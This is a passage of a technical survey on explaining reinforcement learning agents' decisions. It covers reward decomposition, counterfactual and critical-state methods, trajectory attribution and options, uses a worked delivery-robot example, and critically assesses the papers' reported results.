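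Suppose the delivery robot's state contains the kind of parcel and the chance of a slip, measured in steps of ten percentage points, and the robot takes the long route when the two routes tie. With an ordinary parcel, it takes the short route if the chance of a slip is 30% or less. With a fragile parcel, it takes the short route only if the chance is 10% or less. Starting from an ordinary parcel and a 20% chance, the robustness region therefore contains six states: four with an ordinary parcel and two with a fragile one. The only minimal counterfactual is a fragile parcel with a 20% chance, which is one change away from the starting state.

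Elashkin and Grumberg tried the method on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the taxi was beside the passenger, and the fully trained agent picked the passenger up. The region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. A half-trained agent went north, with a region of one state, while the fully trained agent went south, with a region of 125 states.

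So the size of the region does not always show whether a decision is good. For example, an untrained agent beside the passenger drove into a wall, and it would have done the same in nine states. Judging whether a decision is brittle requires knowing which changes should affect it. The result also depends on the choice of variables, which determines which states count as neighbours. Some of those states may never occur in practice.

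The robot takes the same action in all six states of its region, but for different reasons. On a dry floor, slipping does not affect the choice, but a 30% chance of slipping lowers the value of the short route by 3 points. To see how the reasons vary, an explainer has to look at what the robot predicts will happen next.

### Splitting expected reward by kind

A Q-value lumps together everything an agent stands to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named types and learn a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type $c$, so that

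$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, they subtract one set of values from the other. The result, the reward difference explanation, has one number for each type of reward:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

For the robot with an ordinary parcel, this gives:

| Type of reward | Short route | Long route | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
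| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Time | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| Slips | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | +2 |

Three types of reward are easy to take in, but the agent that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the types that settle the matter. Let $d$ be the total of everything that counts against the preferred action:

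$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

For the ordinary parcel, $d$ is 2 and the advantage in time is 4, so time alone is sufficient.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. Let $v$ be the sum of those advantages without the smallest one. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$. Here the time saved is the only advantage in MSX⁺, so $v$ is 0, and the 2 points for slips exceed it. Without the time saved, the agent would have rejected the short route because of the risk of slipping.

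The definitions have more effect when there are more reasons. Suppose an action has advantages worth 5, 3 and 1 points and disadvantages worth 4 and 2. Then $d = 4 + 2 = 6$, and the two largest advantages are enough because they sum to 8. Leaving out the smaller of them gives $v = 5$. Neither disadvantage alone exceeds 5, so MSX⁻ contains both. The explanation omits only the advantage worth 1 point.

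With a fragile parcel, the robot prefers the long route, again by 2 points. The long route now scores 4 points lower than the short one on time and 6 points higher on slips, so slips alone are enough to explain the preference. The Q-values alone would show a 2-point gap in both cases, but not that time and slips had swapped roles.

The separate Q-values are useful only if they reflect what the agent will actually do next. An earlier method trained each one independently, as if the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this method in a small grid containing gold bars, cliffs and a treasure chest. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its Q-value for gold was high for every action that kept the episode going, because that value was trained as if the agent would later fetch the gold, which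 it never did.

Their remedy is to update every component on the assumption that the next action will be the one with the highest total:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$$

The arrow means that training moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. When the agent stores its values in a table, each component provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but in the grid the learned values came very close to the true ones.

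The method was also used to explain an agent's decisions in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a rocket. Besides a bonus for landing and a penalty for crashing, the game gives shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted of shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, although one would expect the danger of a crash to dominate there. The agent landed safely, but the landing bonus and crash penalty, which its designers cared about, hardly affected its decisions.

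An agent trained with reward decomposition chooses actions by summing its value estimates for each type of reward. The explanation uses these same estimates, which is an advantage over saliency maps. However, someone must divide the reward into meaningful types before training, and the explanation can't be more detailed than that division. A chess program rewarded only for winning has no separate reward types to use in an explanation.

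### Splitting expected reward by time

Even a single type of reward arrives at particular moments. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, have the agent predict the reward for each of the next N steps, plus one figure for everything after that:

$$q^{\text{TRD}}_\pi(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0],\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma r_1],\; \ldots,\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{N-1} r_{N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge N}\gamma^i r_i\Big]\Big)$$

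with every average taken from state $s$ and action $a$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so these figures add up to the ordinary Q-value. Nobody can go the other way and recover them from the Q-value alone.

In one example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Decomposed by time step, they are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up. Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

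For the delivery robot, suppose that a slip can happen only on the second step of the short route. With an ordinary parcel, the expected rewards are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −1 | −3 | −1 | 19 | 0 each | 0 | 14 |
| Long route | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 each | 19 | 12 |
| Short minus long | 0 | −2 | 0 | +20 | +1 each | −19 | +2 |

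This shows when the risk arises and how much earlier the delivery comes. It doesn't show that the 2 points lost on the second step are due to slipping, which a decomposition by type would show. The −3 is an average of two outcomes, −1 four times out of five and −11 one time in five.

An existing agent needs some retraining to produce these figures. The network gets N + 1 outputs for each action. The target for the first output is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later output is the network's prediction for the same moment, made one step later and discounted. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games and found no loss of skill. With N = 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, averaging 399 points against 387 in Breakout. Training ran about 10% slower.

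In Space Invaders, the retrained agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, roughly as often as it could hit an alien. These agents' training caps rewards at 1, so where a step can bring only 0 or 1, the expected reward is also the probability of getting one. The expected reward had sharp peaks for the nearest hits and low humps spread over several steps for later ones, because the agent could not predict when the later hits would come.

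They also compared firing with doing nothing at one moment in Seaquest, a submarine game. Firing was predicted to bring a reward slightly sooner, and after that the predictions were the same. Presumably an agent that held its fire would have shot a moment later. Firing at that moment therefore made very little difference, which a saliency map of the same moment would not have shown.

Such charts suit people who know reinforcement learning. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) later used a language model to describe them in words for other readers, and tested the descriptions on people trying to identify an agent's goal.

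### Showing the action not taken

An explainer can show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, instead of giving them numbers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that does this in a driving simulator. At a chosen moment, the simulation forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps. A video shows both versions of the car at once, one in green and one in red, as they move apart.

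Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field tested their method on people. Amitai and colleagues ran two such studies. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four moments from an agent's driving and then judged, for pairs of these rewards, which one carried more weight for the agent. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation throughout. In the second, 49 participants saw all three kinds that explained individual decisions.

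| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the chosen moments only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either method alone in both studies. The paper describes each method alone as better than guessing, but if participants simply chose between two rewards, guessing would average 50%, and only the combination beat that. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last and 57% ranked COViz alone first, although COViz alone led to the fewest correct answers. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which one informs them.

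For the robot at the junction, COViz would show one trip down each corridor. The study's videos covered seven steps after the decision, so the video of the long route would end one step before the delivery. A bigger problem is that one time in five, the video of the short route would include a slip and make a good choice look like a mistake. Each video shows only one possible outcome of an action, but the robot's choice depends on the average outcome.

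COViz also changes just one action, and Amitai and colleagues note that an agent can often undo the change at once. When they picked moments by the gap in Q-value between actions, the two cars in the video did almost the same thing, so they had to use the difference in estimated value a few steps later instead. One would expect this from Tallec and colleagues' result about rapid commands, since a single short action hardly affects the return. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions, which would mean explaining more than a single action.

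### Actions that make later actions possible

Some actions bring no benefit of their own but allow the agent to do something else. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) build explanations around what psychologists call opportunity chains, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, rain that freezes overnight enables someone to slip, and the slip causes an injury.

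One study began by asking 30 people to explain, in their own words, what agents were doing in the strategy game StarCraft II. In their 240 explanations, people most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by what the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

Their method combines three parts. A small decision tree, trained to imitate the agent, supplies the features the action depended on. A graph of causes and effects, which the researchers draw by hand, links each action to the rewards it eventually leads to. A neural network trained on the agent's past behaviour predicts the "distal action", the later action that the current one makes possible. When a user asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks, the method generates the explanation that the agent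 has fewer units than the ideal 18, that training a marine enables it to attack, and that its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

They tested this on 90 people. In two tasks, fighting an enemy and rescuing a lost unit, participants predicted the agent's next action. In a third, they worked with the agent to build a series of structures and picked the action that would help it most. Before answering in each task, some participants saw explanations that included the later action, some saw causal explanations that left it out, and some saw no explanation.

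| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both 50% and 53% for the causal explanations in the first task.) Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three tasks, but they beat causal explanations by a statistically significant margin only in the task where people and the agent built together. Each step in that task made the next one possible, so knowing the next step should help most there.

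The results are less informative about whether the explanations are true of the agent. The decision tree matched about 97% of the StarCraft agent's actions but only 68% of a simulated walking robot's, and where the tree is wrong, its explanation describes a different policy. The enabling relationships come from the hand-drawn graph, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one may be infeasible in larger problems.

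Very few other methods explain an action by later actions. Saulières found one work that does so directly, a student advising system that recommends a course because it leads to other courses.

### The plan and the next case

A correct explanation can be confusing if it leaves out later actions. Suppose the robot is at the junction with a fragile parcel and too little battery for the long route, but can charge there in one step. Charging and then taking the long route is worth 20 − 9 = 11, and taking the short route at once is worth 10, so the robot charges. Compared with leaving at once, charging scores 5 lower on time and 6 higher on slips. By the definition of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the minimal sufficient reason for charging is slips. This is correct, but charging a battery does not itself prevent slips. The supervisor needs to know that the robot is charging so that it can take the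 long route, and that the long route is dry. Scores for the charging step alone do not describe this nine-step plan.

An explanation of one action may also fail to apply to other cases. With an ordinary parcel, the robot that weighs time against slips and the robot that always takes the shortest corridor both choose the short route. An analyst who estimates the Q-values from simulated runs will get +4 for time and −2 for slips for both. The explanation "it saves more time than it risks in slips" then seems equally good for either robot, although the second ignores slips. With a fragile parcel, the second robot still takes the short route, but the explanation is now false because the robot gains 4 points in time and loses 6 to slips.

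STACHE would catch this difference, because a fragile parcel is one change away and the method checks which action the policy would take there. It would help less with behavior that appears only in another building, many changes away from the junction the supervisor first asked about.

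## Episodes and segments

On Tuesday's delivery, the robot slipped on the second step of the short route and finished with a return of 6. An explanation of its turn at the junction covers only the first step. To explain whole episodes, researchers look for the steps that decided the result, or work out which different actions would have changed it.

### Predicting the result from the steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats the agent as a black box. It records many episodes and the final reward of each, then trains a separate model to predict the reward from the episode. This model is designed to show how much each step contributes to the prediction.

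A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, first turns every step into a list of numbers and summarises the whole episode in another list. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then assigns each step a single number. Steps get similar numbers if they resemble each other or belong to similar episodes. Finally, a linear regression adds the numbers up:

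$$y_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,F^{(i)}_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_i$ is the final reward of episode i, $F^{(i)}_t$ is the number for step t, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The weight $w_t$ measures how important step t is.

These weights are the same for every episode, so $w_{30}$ describes the thirtieth step of games in general. This suits games that follow much the same timetable, but not deliveries where a slip can happen at any time. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that are closely correlated with the generally important ones under the Gaussian process. They also describe a version in which a small network produces new weights for each episode.

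To check the highlighted steps, they replay a recorded episode up to the longest unbroken run of them, force the agent to act at random during that run, and let it finish the game normally. If the run takes up a fraction $p_l$ of the episode and shifts the reward by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is

$$\log p_l - \log p_d$$

A low score is good because it means a short run made a big difference. EDGE scored best in Pong and in two contests between simulated players. Guo and colleagues also took 2,000 games the agent had won, found the 30 steps that were most often critical, and forced random actions at those steps in new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the next-best method. In the other two games, EDGE's lead over the next-best method was less than 3 points.

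A step that predicts the result is not necessarily the one where the agent went wrong. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier. The delivery robot's runs with an ordinary parcel are also identical until the second step, where the return becomes 6 if the robot slips and 16 if it doesn't. A model can predict the return perfectly from whether the robot slips, so the earlier turn at the junction adds no information, although that turn exposed the robot to the risk.

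Other researchers have reused the idea of predicting an episode's result and then looking for the parts of the episode that the prediction depends on. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) masks parts of a video to see which ones affect the predicted return. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence against backdoors (hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave), builds its model using EDGE's procedure.

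### Randomising the steps that don't matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene on the agent instead of predicting its reward. They train a second network, the mask, which sees each state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random different one. If $\bar\pi$ is the original agent, $\pi$ is the agent with the mask, and $\eta$ is the expected total reward, the mask learns to keep

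$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

as small as possible while replacing many actions. Without the second requirement, it could simply leave every action alone. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged there. In Pong, the agent can move at random just after it has hit the ball, but not when the ball is about to reach its paddle.

Across ten games, the masked agents' total reward differed from the originals' by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. StateMask also beat EDGE and two methods based on value estimates on EDGE's own test. When Cheng and colleagues forced random actions at the 10% of steps that StateMask rated most critical, the agent's win rate in the card game DouDizhu fell by 30 points, but it hardly changed when they used the steps that EDGE picked. They argue that EDGE's statistical model cannot handle long trajectories, which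 seems likely. But the test gives StateMask some advantage, because StateMask also learns by randomising actions.

In a user study, 41 people also watched videos with the critical steps highlighted and chose the method that best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. This is weak evidence because a viewer's intuition about how the game should go may be wrong about a particular agent, and participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do.

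The critical states can also help engineers improve an agent. Cheng and colleagues restarted training from them and raised win rates by less than 3 points in the four games they report in the main paper. *RICE* (2024) simplifies training the mask by adding a reward bonus for each action the mask replaces, and it also restarts the agent's training from critical states.

StateMask's scores are based on the average reward. The robot's junction therefore gets the same score of 2 points whatever happened on Tuesday, although the long route would have earned a reward of 12 instead of 6 that day. Cheng and colleagues point out the related weakness that the method may miss states in the same trajectory whose good and bad effects cancel out.

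### What other actions would have changed

A counterfactual sequence is a list of actions, close to the ones the agent took, that would have made the same episode end better. For Tuesday's delivery, the sequence changes only one action, the turn at the junction.

Finding such a sequence is harder when the environment is random, because somebody has to say how it would have responded to actions that nobody took. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write each new state as a function of the old state, the action and some noise:

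$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The noise $U_t$ represents luck. The method infers which values of $U_t$ fit what actually happened, then holds them fixed and changes the actions.

It then searches for the best sequence with at most k changes. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest average reward obtainable in the last r steps from state s with c changes left, and let $a$ be the action actually taken at that point. The value of keeping the action is

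$$R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c)$$

and the value of replacing it with some other action $b$ is

$$R(s,b) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,b)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)$$

where $P_\tau$ is the probability of the next state given the luck in the recorded episode. $h(s,r,c)$ is the larger of the first value and the best of the second over all $b$. The algorithm starts from the last step and works backwards, which guarantees the best answer under the assumed model without having to try every sequence.

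The result depends heavily on that assumption about luck. Suppose the robot can keep to the left or the right side of the short corridor and slips 20% of the time on either. On Tuesday it kept left and slipped. If one spill had covered the whole floor, the robot would have slipped on the right as well and still finished with a return of 6. If the two sides get wet independently, it would have slipped on the right only one time in five, for an average return of 14. We can't distinguish these cases from any record of slips, because no run uses both sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues choose the Gumbel-Max model, in which an outcome stays the same unless the new action makes it less likely relative to the alternatives. Under this model, the robot would have slipped on the right too.

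Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the method on decisions by human therapists, using records of 73 patients treated for depression over 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was symptom severity on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme of the session. When the method could change three sessions, the average outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which they take as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. For one patient it improved by 9.5%, mainly by replacing work on thought patterns with behavioural activation when the symptoms began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this advice sensible. The result is still not evidence that the patient would have improved, because the model's only information about a patient is symptom severity.

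A single slip can also make the better route look like a mistake in hindsight. A supervisor who responded by sending every ordinary parcel the long way would lose an average of 2 points per delivery.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, partly address this by asking whether an alternative would also work with different luck. The user first defines a failure, such as a car crash, and the method looks for changes to the last k actions that avoid it. An acceptable sequence must avoid the failure in the original episode. Beyond that, the search prefers sequences that:

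- change few actions, and change them only slightly;
- change recent actions rather than early ones;
- avoid the failure in many simulated versions of the episode with different luck.

These aims conflict, so an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate sequences, keeping those that no other candidate beats on every aim. The user gets several ways to avoid the crash, such as braking or changing lanes.

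In a highway simulator, an agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. For 89% of the crashes, ACTER found changes to the last five actions that would have avoided the crash. The baselines used various measures to pick the most important of the five steps, then tried random replacements for the action at that step. Picking the step where the agent was least certain avoided 53% of the crashes. Picking the step with the widest gap between the best and worst Q-values avoided only 23%, so the step where the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimates is often not one where a different action would have prevented the crash. The comparison somewhat favors ACTER, which could change several actions while the baselines could change only one.

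On average, ACTER's highway sequences also avoided the crash in 85% of simulations with different traffic. In a second test, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found a way to save the plant in all 62 failed episodes, but the reported robustness to other weather is 0.0 for every method that found a solution. The paper nevertheless describes ACTER as the most robust in both tests.

Gajcin and Dusparic then showed ten crashes to 60 people. Half of them learned which action to change and what to do instead, and half learned only which action to change. Everyone then had to diagnose new crashes without help:

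| Explanation during training | Found the action to change | Found a change that avoided the crash | 
|---|---|---|
| Action and its replacement | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Action only | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The fuller explanations made no real difference to performance, but people who received them were significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Users' impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned, as were the preferences that Amitai and colleagues recorded for videos of single decisions. People may also learn little about the next crash from seeing how one crash could have been avoided, particularly if they see only ten examples.

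### Ranking whole trajectories

When there are thousands of recorded episodes, someone must choose which to explain. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) scores each trajectory by the average importance of its states. It takes a common measure of a state's importance, the gap between the best and worst Q-values, and multiplies it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, where V is the expected return from a state.

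They applied this to trajectories recorded throughout training, which included both good and bad runs. In Lunar Lander, the top five trajectories had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by the Q-value gap alone picked trajectories with an average reward of 117, all of which reached the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70.

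To explain the chosen trajectory, Clifford and colleagues forbid the action the agent took at each step, one step at a time, and let the agent continue from there. In Acrobot, every alternative produced this way took longer than the original, so they could use the comparison to answer "why this path?" For the trajectory chosen by the Q-value gap, some alternatives were shorter.

The method is better at finding successful runs than at explaining them. Multiplying by closeness to the goal favours trajectories that are going well, which an analyst could find by sorting the recordings by reward. Averaging over steps also lowers the scores of longer trajectories. Suppose the robot's choice matters only at the junction. The gap there is 2 points for either kind of parcel, but before the adjustment for the goal, the four-step delivery of an ordinary parcel scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the eight-step delivery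 of a fragile one scores 2/8 = 0.25. Clifford and colleagues found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its trajectories are equally good. They suggest looking instead for the few critical states within one trajectory.

### Cutting a trajectory into segments

Some questions concern a stretch of behaviour that recurs in many episodes. Suppose the robot takes 40 steps in a recorded delivery, spending 12 recharging, 10 crossing a wet floor and 18 waiting for a lift. To compare this wait with waits in other episodes, an analyst first has to find where the wait begins and ends.

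The simplest way to segment a trajectory is to cut it into windows of fixed length. With 20-step windows, the first contains all the recharging and most of the crossing, and the second contains the end of the crossing and the whole wait. Shorter windows are less likely to mix activities but may be too short to show what the robot is doing. Overlapping windows help when a cut splits an activity, but they count some steps twice.

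Change-point detection puts a boundary wherever the pattern of some measurement, such as speed, changes. Here speed would give the right cuts, after steps 12 and 22. But if the robot had gone straight from recharging to waiting, a method based on speed would have missed the boundary, because the robot stands still during both. The analyst still has to work out which segments from different days show the same behaviour.

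A third option is to learn labels from many trajectories and cut each trajectory wherever its label changes. This sets the boundaries and groups similar segments, but both depend on what the learning method treats as similar. The method might group all the robot's waits together or separate them by floor, and nothing in the recordings makes either grouping the correct one.

### Tracing a decision to past trajectories

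Trajectory attribution, which Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the agent repeatedly, leaving out one cluster of similar trajectories each time, to see which decisions change. For example, if an engineer removes all recordings of slips from the robot's training data and the retrained robot sends fragile parcels down the short corridor, those recordings help explain why it normally takes the long route.

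The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* reports the size of the effects in a 7 × 7 grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The 60 training trajectories formed ten clusters, some with an obvious theme such as falling into the lava. The method traced half of all decisions to the most influential cluster. Removing that cluster changed the agent's action in about 16% of states, and the estimated return from the starting position fell only from 0.307 to 0.287.

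A cluster can strongly affect the return without explaining many decisions. In Seaquest, removing one cluster cut the estimated return from 3.57 to 2.01, the largest drop, but the method attributed no decisions to that cluster. It attributed 60% of decisions to another cluster, whose removal left the estimate at 2.70. In a third game, Q\*bert, removing one cluster gave a higher estimate than training on all trajectories, contrary to the original claim that dropping trajectories lowers it. The reproducers also could not support the claim that people can identify which trajectories influenced a decision, because the original experiment was too limited.

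Removing one cluster at a time can also hide an influence. Suppose two clusters both contain recordings of slips. If either one is removed, the robot still learns from the other to avoid the wet floor with fragile parcels, so its decisions stay the same and the method attributes them to neither cluster.

### From trajectories to behaviours

Rishav and colleagues use shorter segments in place of whole trajectories. To find these segments, they first learn a fixed vocabulary of codes, 16 for a small grid world and 128 for more complicated environments. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, reads a sequence of states and actions and converts each step to the nearest code. A second network learns to predict future states from the codes, which forces the codes to carry useful information.

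A behaviour usually lasts several steps and may use several codes, so the method then groups them. It builds a graph in which each node is a code and the links show how often one code follows another and how similar they are. Using only the transitions could split a behaviour because of small variations, or merge two behaviours that often follow each other. Spectral clustering, a way of dividing a graph into closely connected groups, then produces the behaviours. (The printed formula for the links adds the squared distance between two codes, which would draw dissimilar codes together. The stated purpose requires the opposite.)

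To explain an action, they train a separate model to imitate each behaviour and see which model's output comes closest to the agent's. Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues, they don't remove any data, so the result shows which behaviour an action resembles, not which data caused the agent to choose it. If a robot stops in front of a lift, the closest model might be "waiting", even if the robot learned to stop there from recordings of recharging.

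In Seaquest, the method found ten behaviours, including moving left, moving right and refilling oxygen, but three are labelled "exploration variety" and another is labelled a "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues tuned the weight of the similarity term so that people could interpret the clusters, and they acknowledge that some are still hard to interpret. They describe one behaviour of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, as running on the hind legs in their list but on the front legs in a caption. They call the attributions highly accurate but support this with example sequences rather than a measured accuracy or a user study.

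These segments describe what the agent has done. Unlike options, the formal version of skills, they don't specify when the agent could start or stop a behaviour.

### Removing one behaviour at a time

*TREX* combines segments with retraining. The user weights the agent's objectives, for example 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy. The same trained agent, called the expert, adjusts its behaviour when the weights change.

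For each set of weights, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with the agent acting at random 5% of the time.
2. Cut them into windows of 20 steps that overlap by five. A full-length episode gives about 33 windows, so there are about 825 in all.
3. Convert each window to a list of numbers using the expert's own network, and group similar windows into clusters.
4. Train one new policy on all the windows, as a surrogate for the expert, and one more policy for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
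5. Compare the returns of these policies for each objective.

The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with equal weights:

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Change in speed | Change in energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1781 | 2129 | | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2387 | 1813 | +34% | −15% |
| Without cluster 1 | 2206 | 2004 | +24% | −6% |
| Without cluster 2 | 1273 | 2360 | −29% | +11% |

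Without cluster 0, the policy runs faster and saves less energy. Images of typical windows fit this result, with short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2. The paper's discussion section reports the opposite effects, which is evidently a mistake, since the images match the table.

To find clusters that affect the balance between objectives, *TREX* defines an attribution score. If $\Delta R^i$ is the fraction of the return for objective i that is lost by removing a cluster, and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective, the intended score is

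$$\text{RAS} = |w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2|$$

For cluster 0, the formula gives |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244, but the table lists 0.488, which is the difference without the weights. All the HalfCheetah scores omit the weights, while those for the other two simulated robots, Ant and Swimmer, follow the formula. Because both weights are 0.5, the error doubles every HalfCheetah score and leaves their ranking unchanged, but the printed scores aren't comparable with those for Ant and Swimmer.

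The score is also designed to be near zero for behaviours that help both objectives. Ant, for example, is rewarded for the distance it covers in each of two directions. With equal weights, removing its cluster of fast diagonal movement cuts one return by 14% and the other by 13%, but the cluster's score is only 0.004. The scores alone therefore don't show that this is the most useful behaviour in the data.

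### Influence, scarce data and chance

Both returns could also fall because the remaining data is too poor to train a good policy, as *TREX* acknowledges. The images of fast diagonal movement, which the paper treats as confirmation that the behaviour itself mattered, would look the same if removing any large group of windows had done as much harm. A better check would be to remove an equal number of windows at random and train again. If the returns fell as far, the loss of data would be enough to explain the result.

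A bigger problem is that the comparisons show how removing a cluster affects a surrogate, a policy trained to imitate the expert, and the imitation is sometimes poor. With equal weights, the surrogate's speed return is 10% below the expert's in HalfCheetah and 23% below in Swimmer, at 100 against 130. Removing one cluster in Swimmer raises it to 126. With a weight of 0.25 on speed, Swimmer's surrogate scores 70 and the expert 51, while a policy trained without one of the clusters scores 50. In both Swimmer cases, removing data brought the speed return closer to the expert's. These differences may have more to do with the imitation than with the expert's behaviour, and the tables give a single figure for each policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

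The clusters also depend on earlier choices. *TREX* uses the expert's network to decide which windows are similar, and another network might group them differently. One of Ant's clusters visibly contains at least two separate groups of windows, so removing it may remove several behaviours at once. Trying more groupings would require a lot more training, since each cluster needs its own policy. For HalfCheetah, three sets of weights required 12 policies with a cluster left out, plus three surrogates.

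Averages over recorded episodes can also hide a behaviour that matters only in rare cases, such as the delivery robot's choice of the long route for fragile parcels. If one parcel in a hundred is fragile, there is a $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%, chance that 25 recorded deliveries include no fragile parcels and therefore no long routes.

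## Skills and options

A segment records something the robot did once. To treat the same behaviour as a skill, an explainer must also specify when the robot could do it again and when it would be finished. An option contains this information. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, define one as

$$o = (\mathcal{I}_o,\ \pi_o,\ \beta_o)$$

The initiation function $\mathcal{I}_o$ determines the states where the option may start, called the initiation set. The internal policy $\pi_o$ picks the actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta_o$ equals 1 in the states where the option stops and 0 elsewhere. A separate policy chooses among the options, and chooses again whenever one stops.

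Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction with a fragile parcel and too little battery for the long route. Three options cover what it can do:

| Option | Where it may start | How it acts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | At the junction, unless the battery is full | Stays at the charging point | When the battery is full |
| Short route | At the junction | Follows the short corridor | At the customer's door |
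| Long route | At the junction, with enough battery for eight steps | Follows the long corridor | At the customer's door |

An option's value is the reward it collects while running plus the value of the state where it stops. If it lasts k steps,

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

For charging, this gives −1 + 12 = 11, compared with 10 for the short route, so the robot charges first. If the supervisor asks why it didn't take the long route at once, the explanation is that the option's initiation set made it unavailable at that battery level. Comparing the Q-values of the available options would not reveal this.

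### Why this skill, and why this movement

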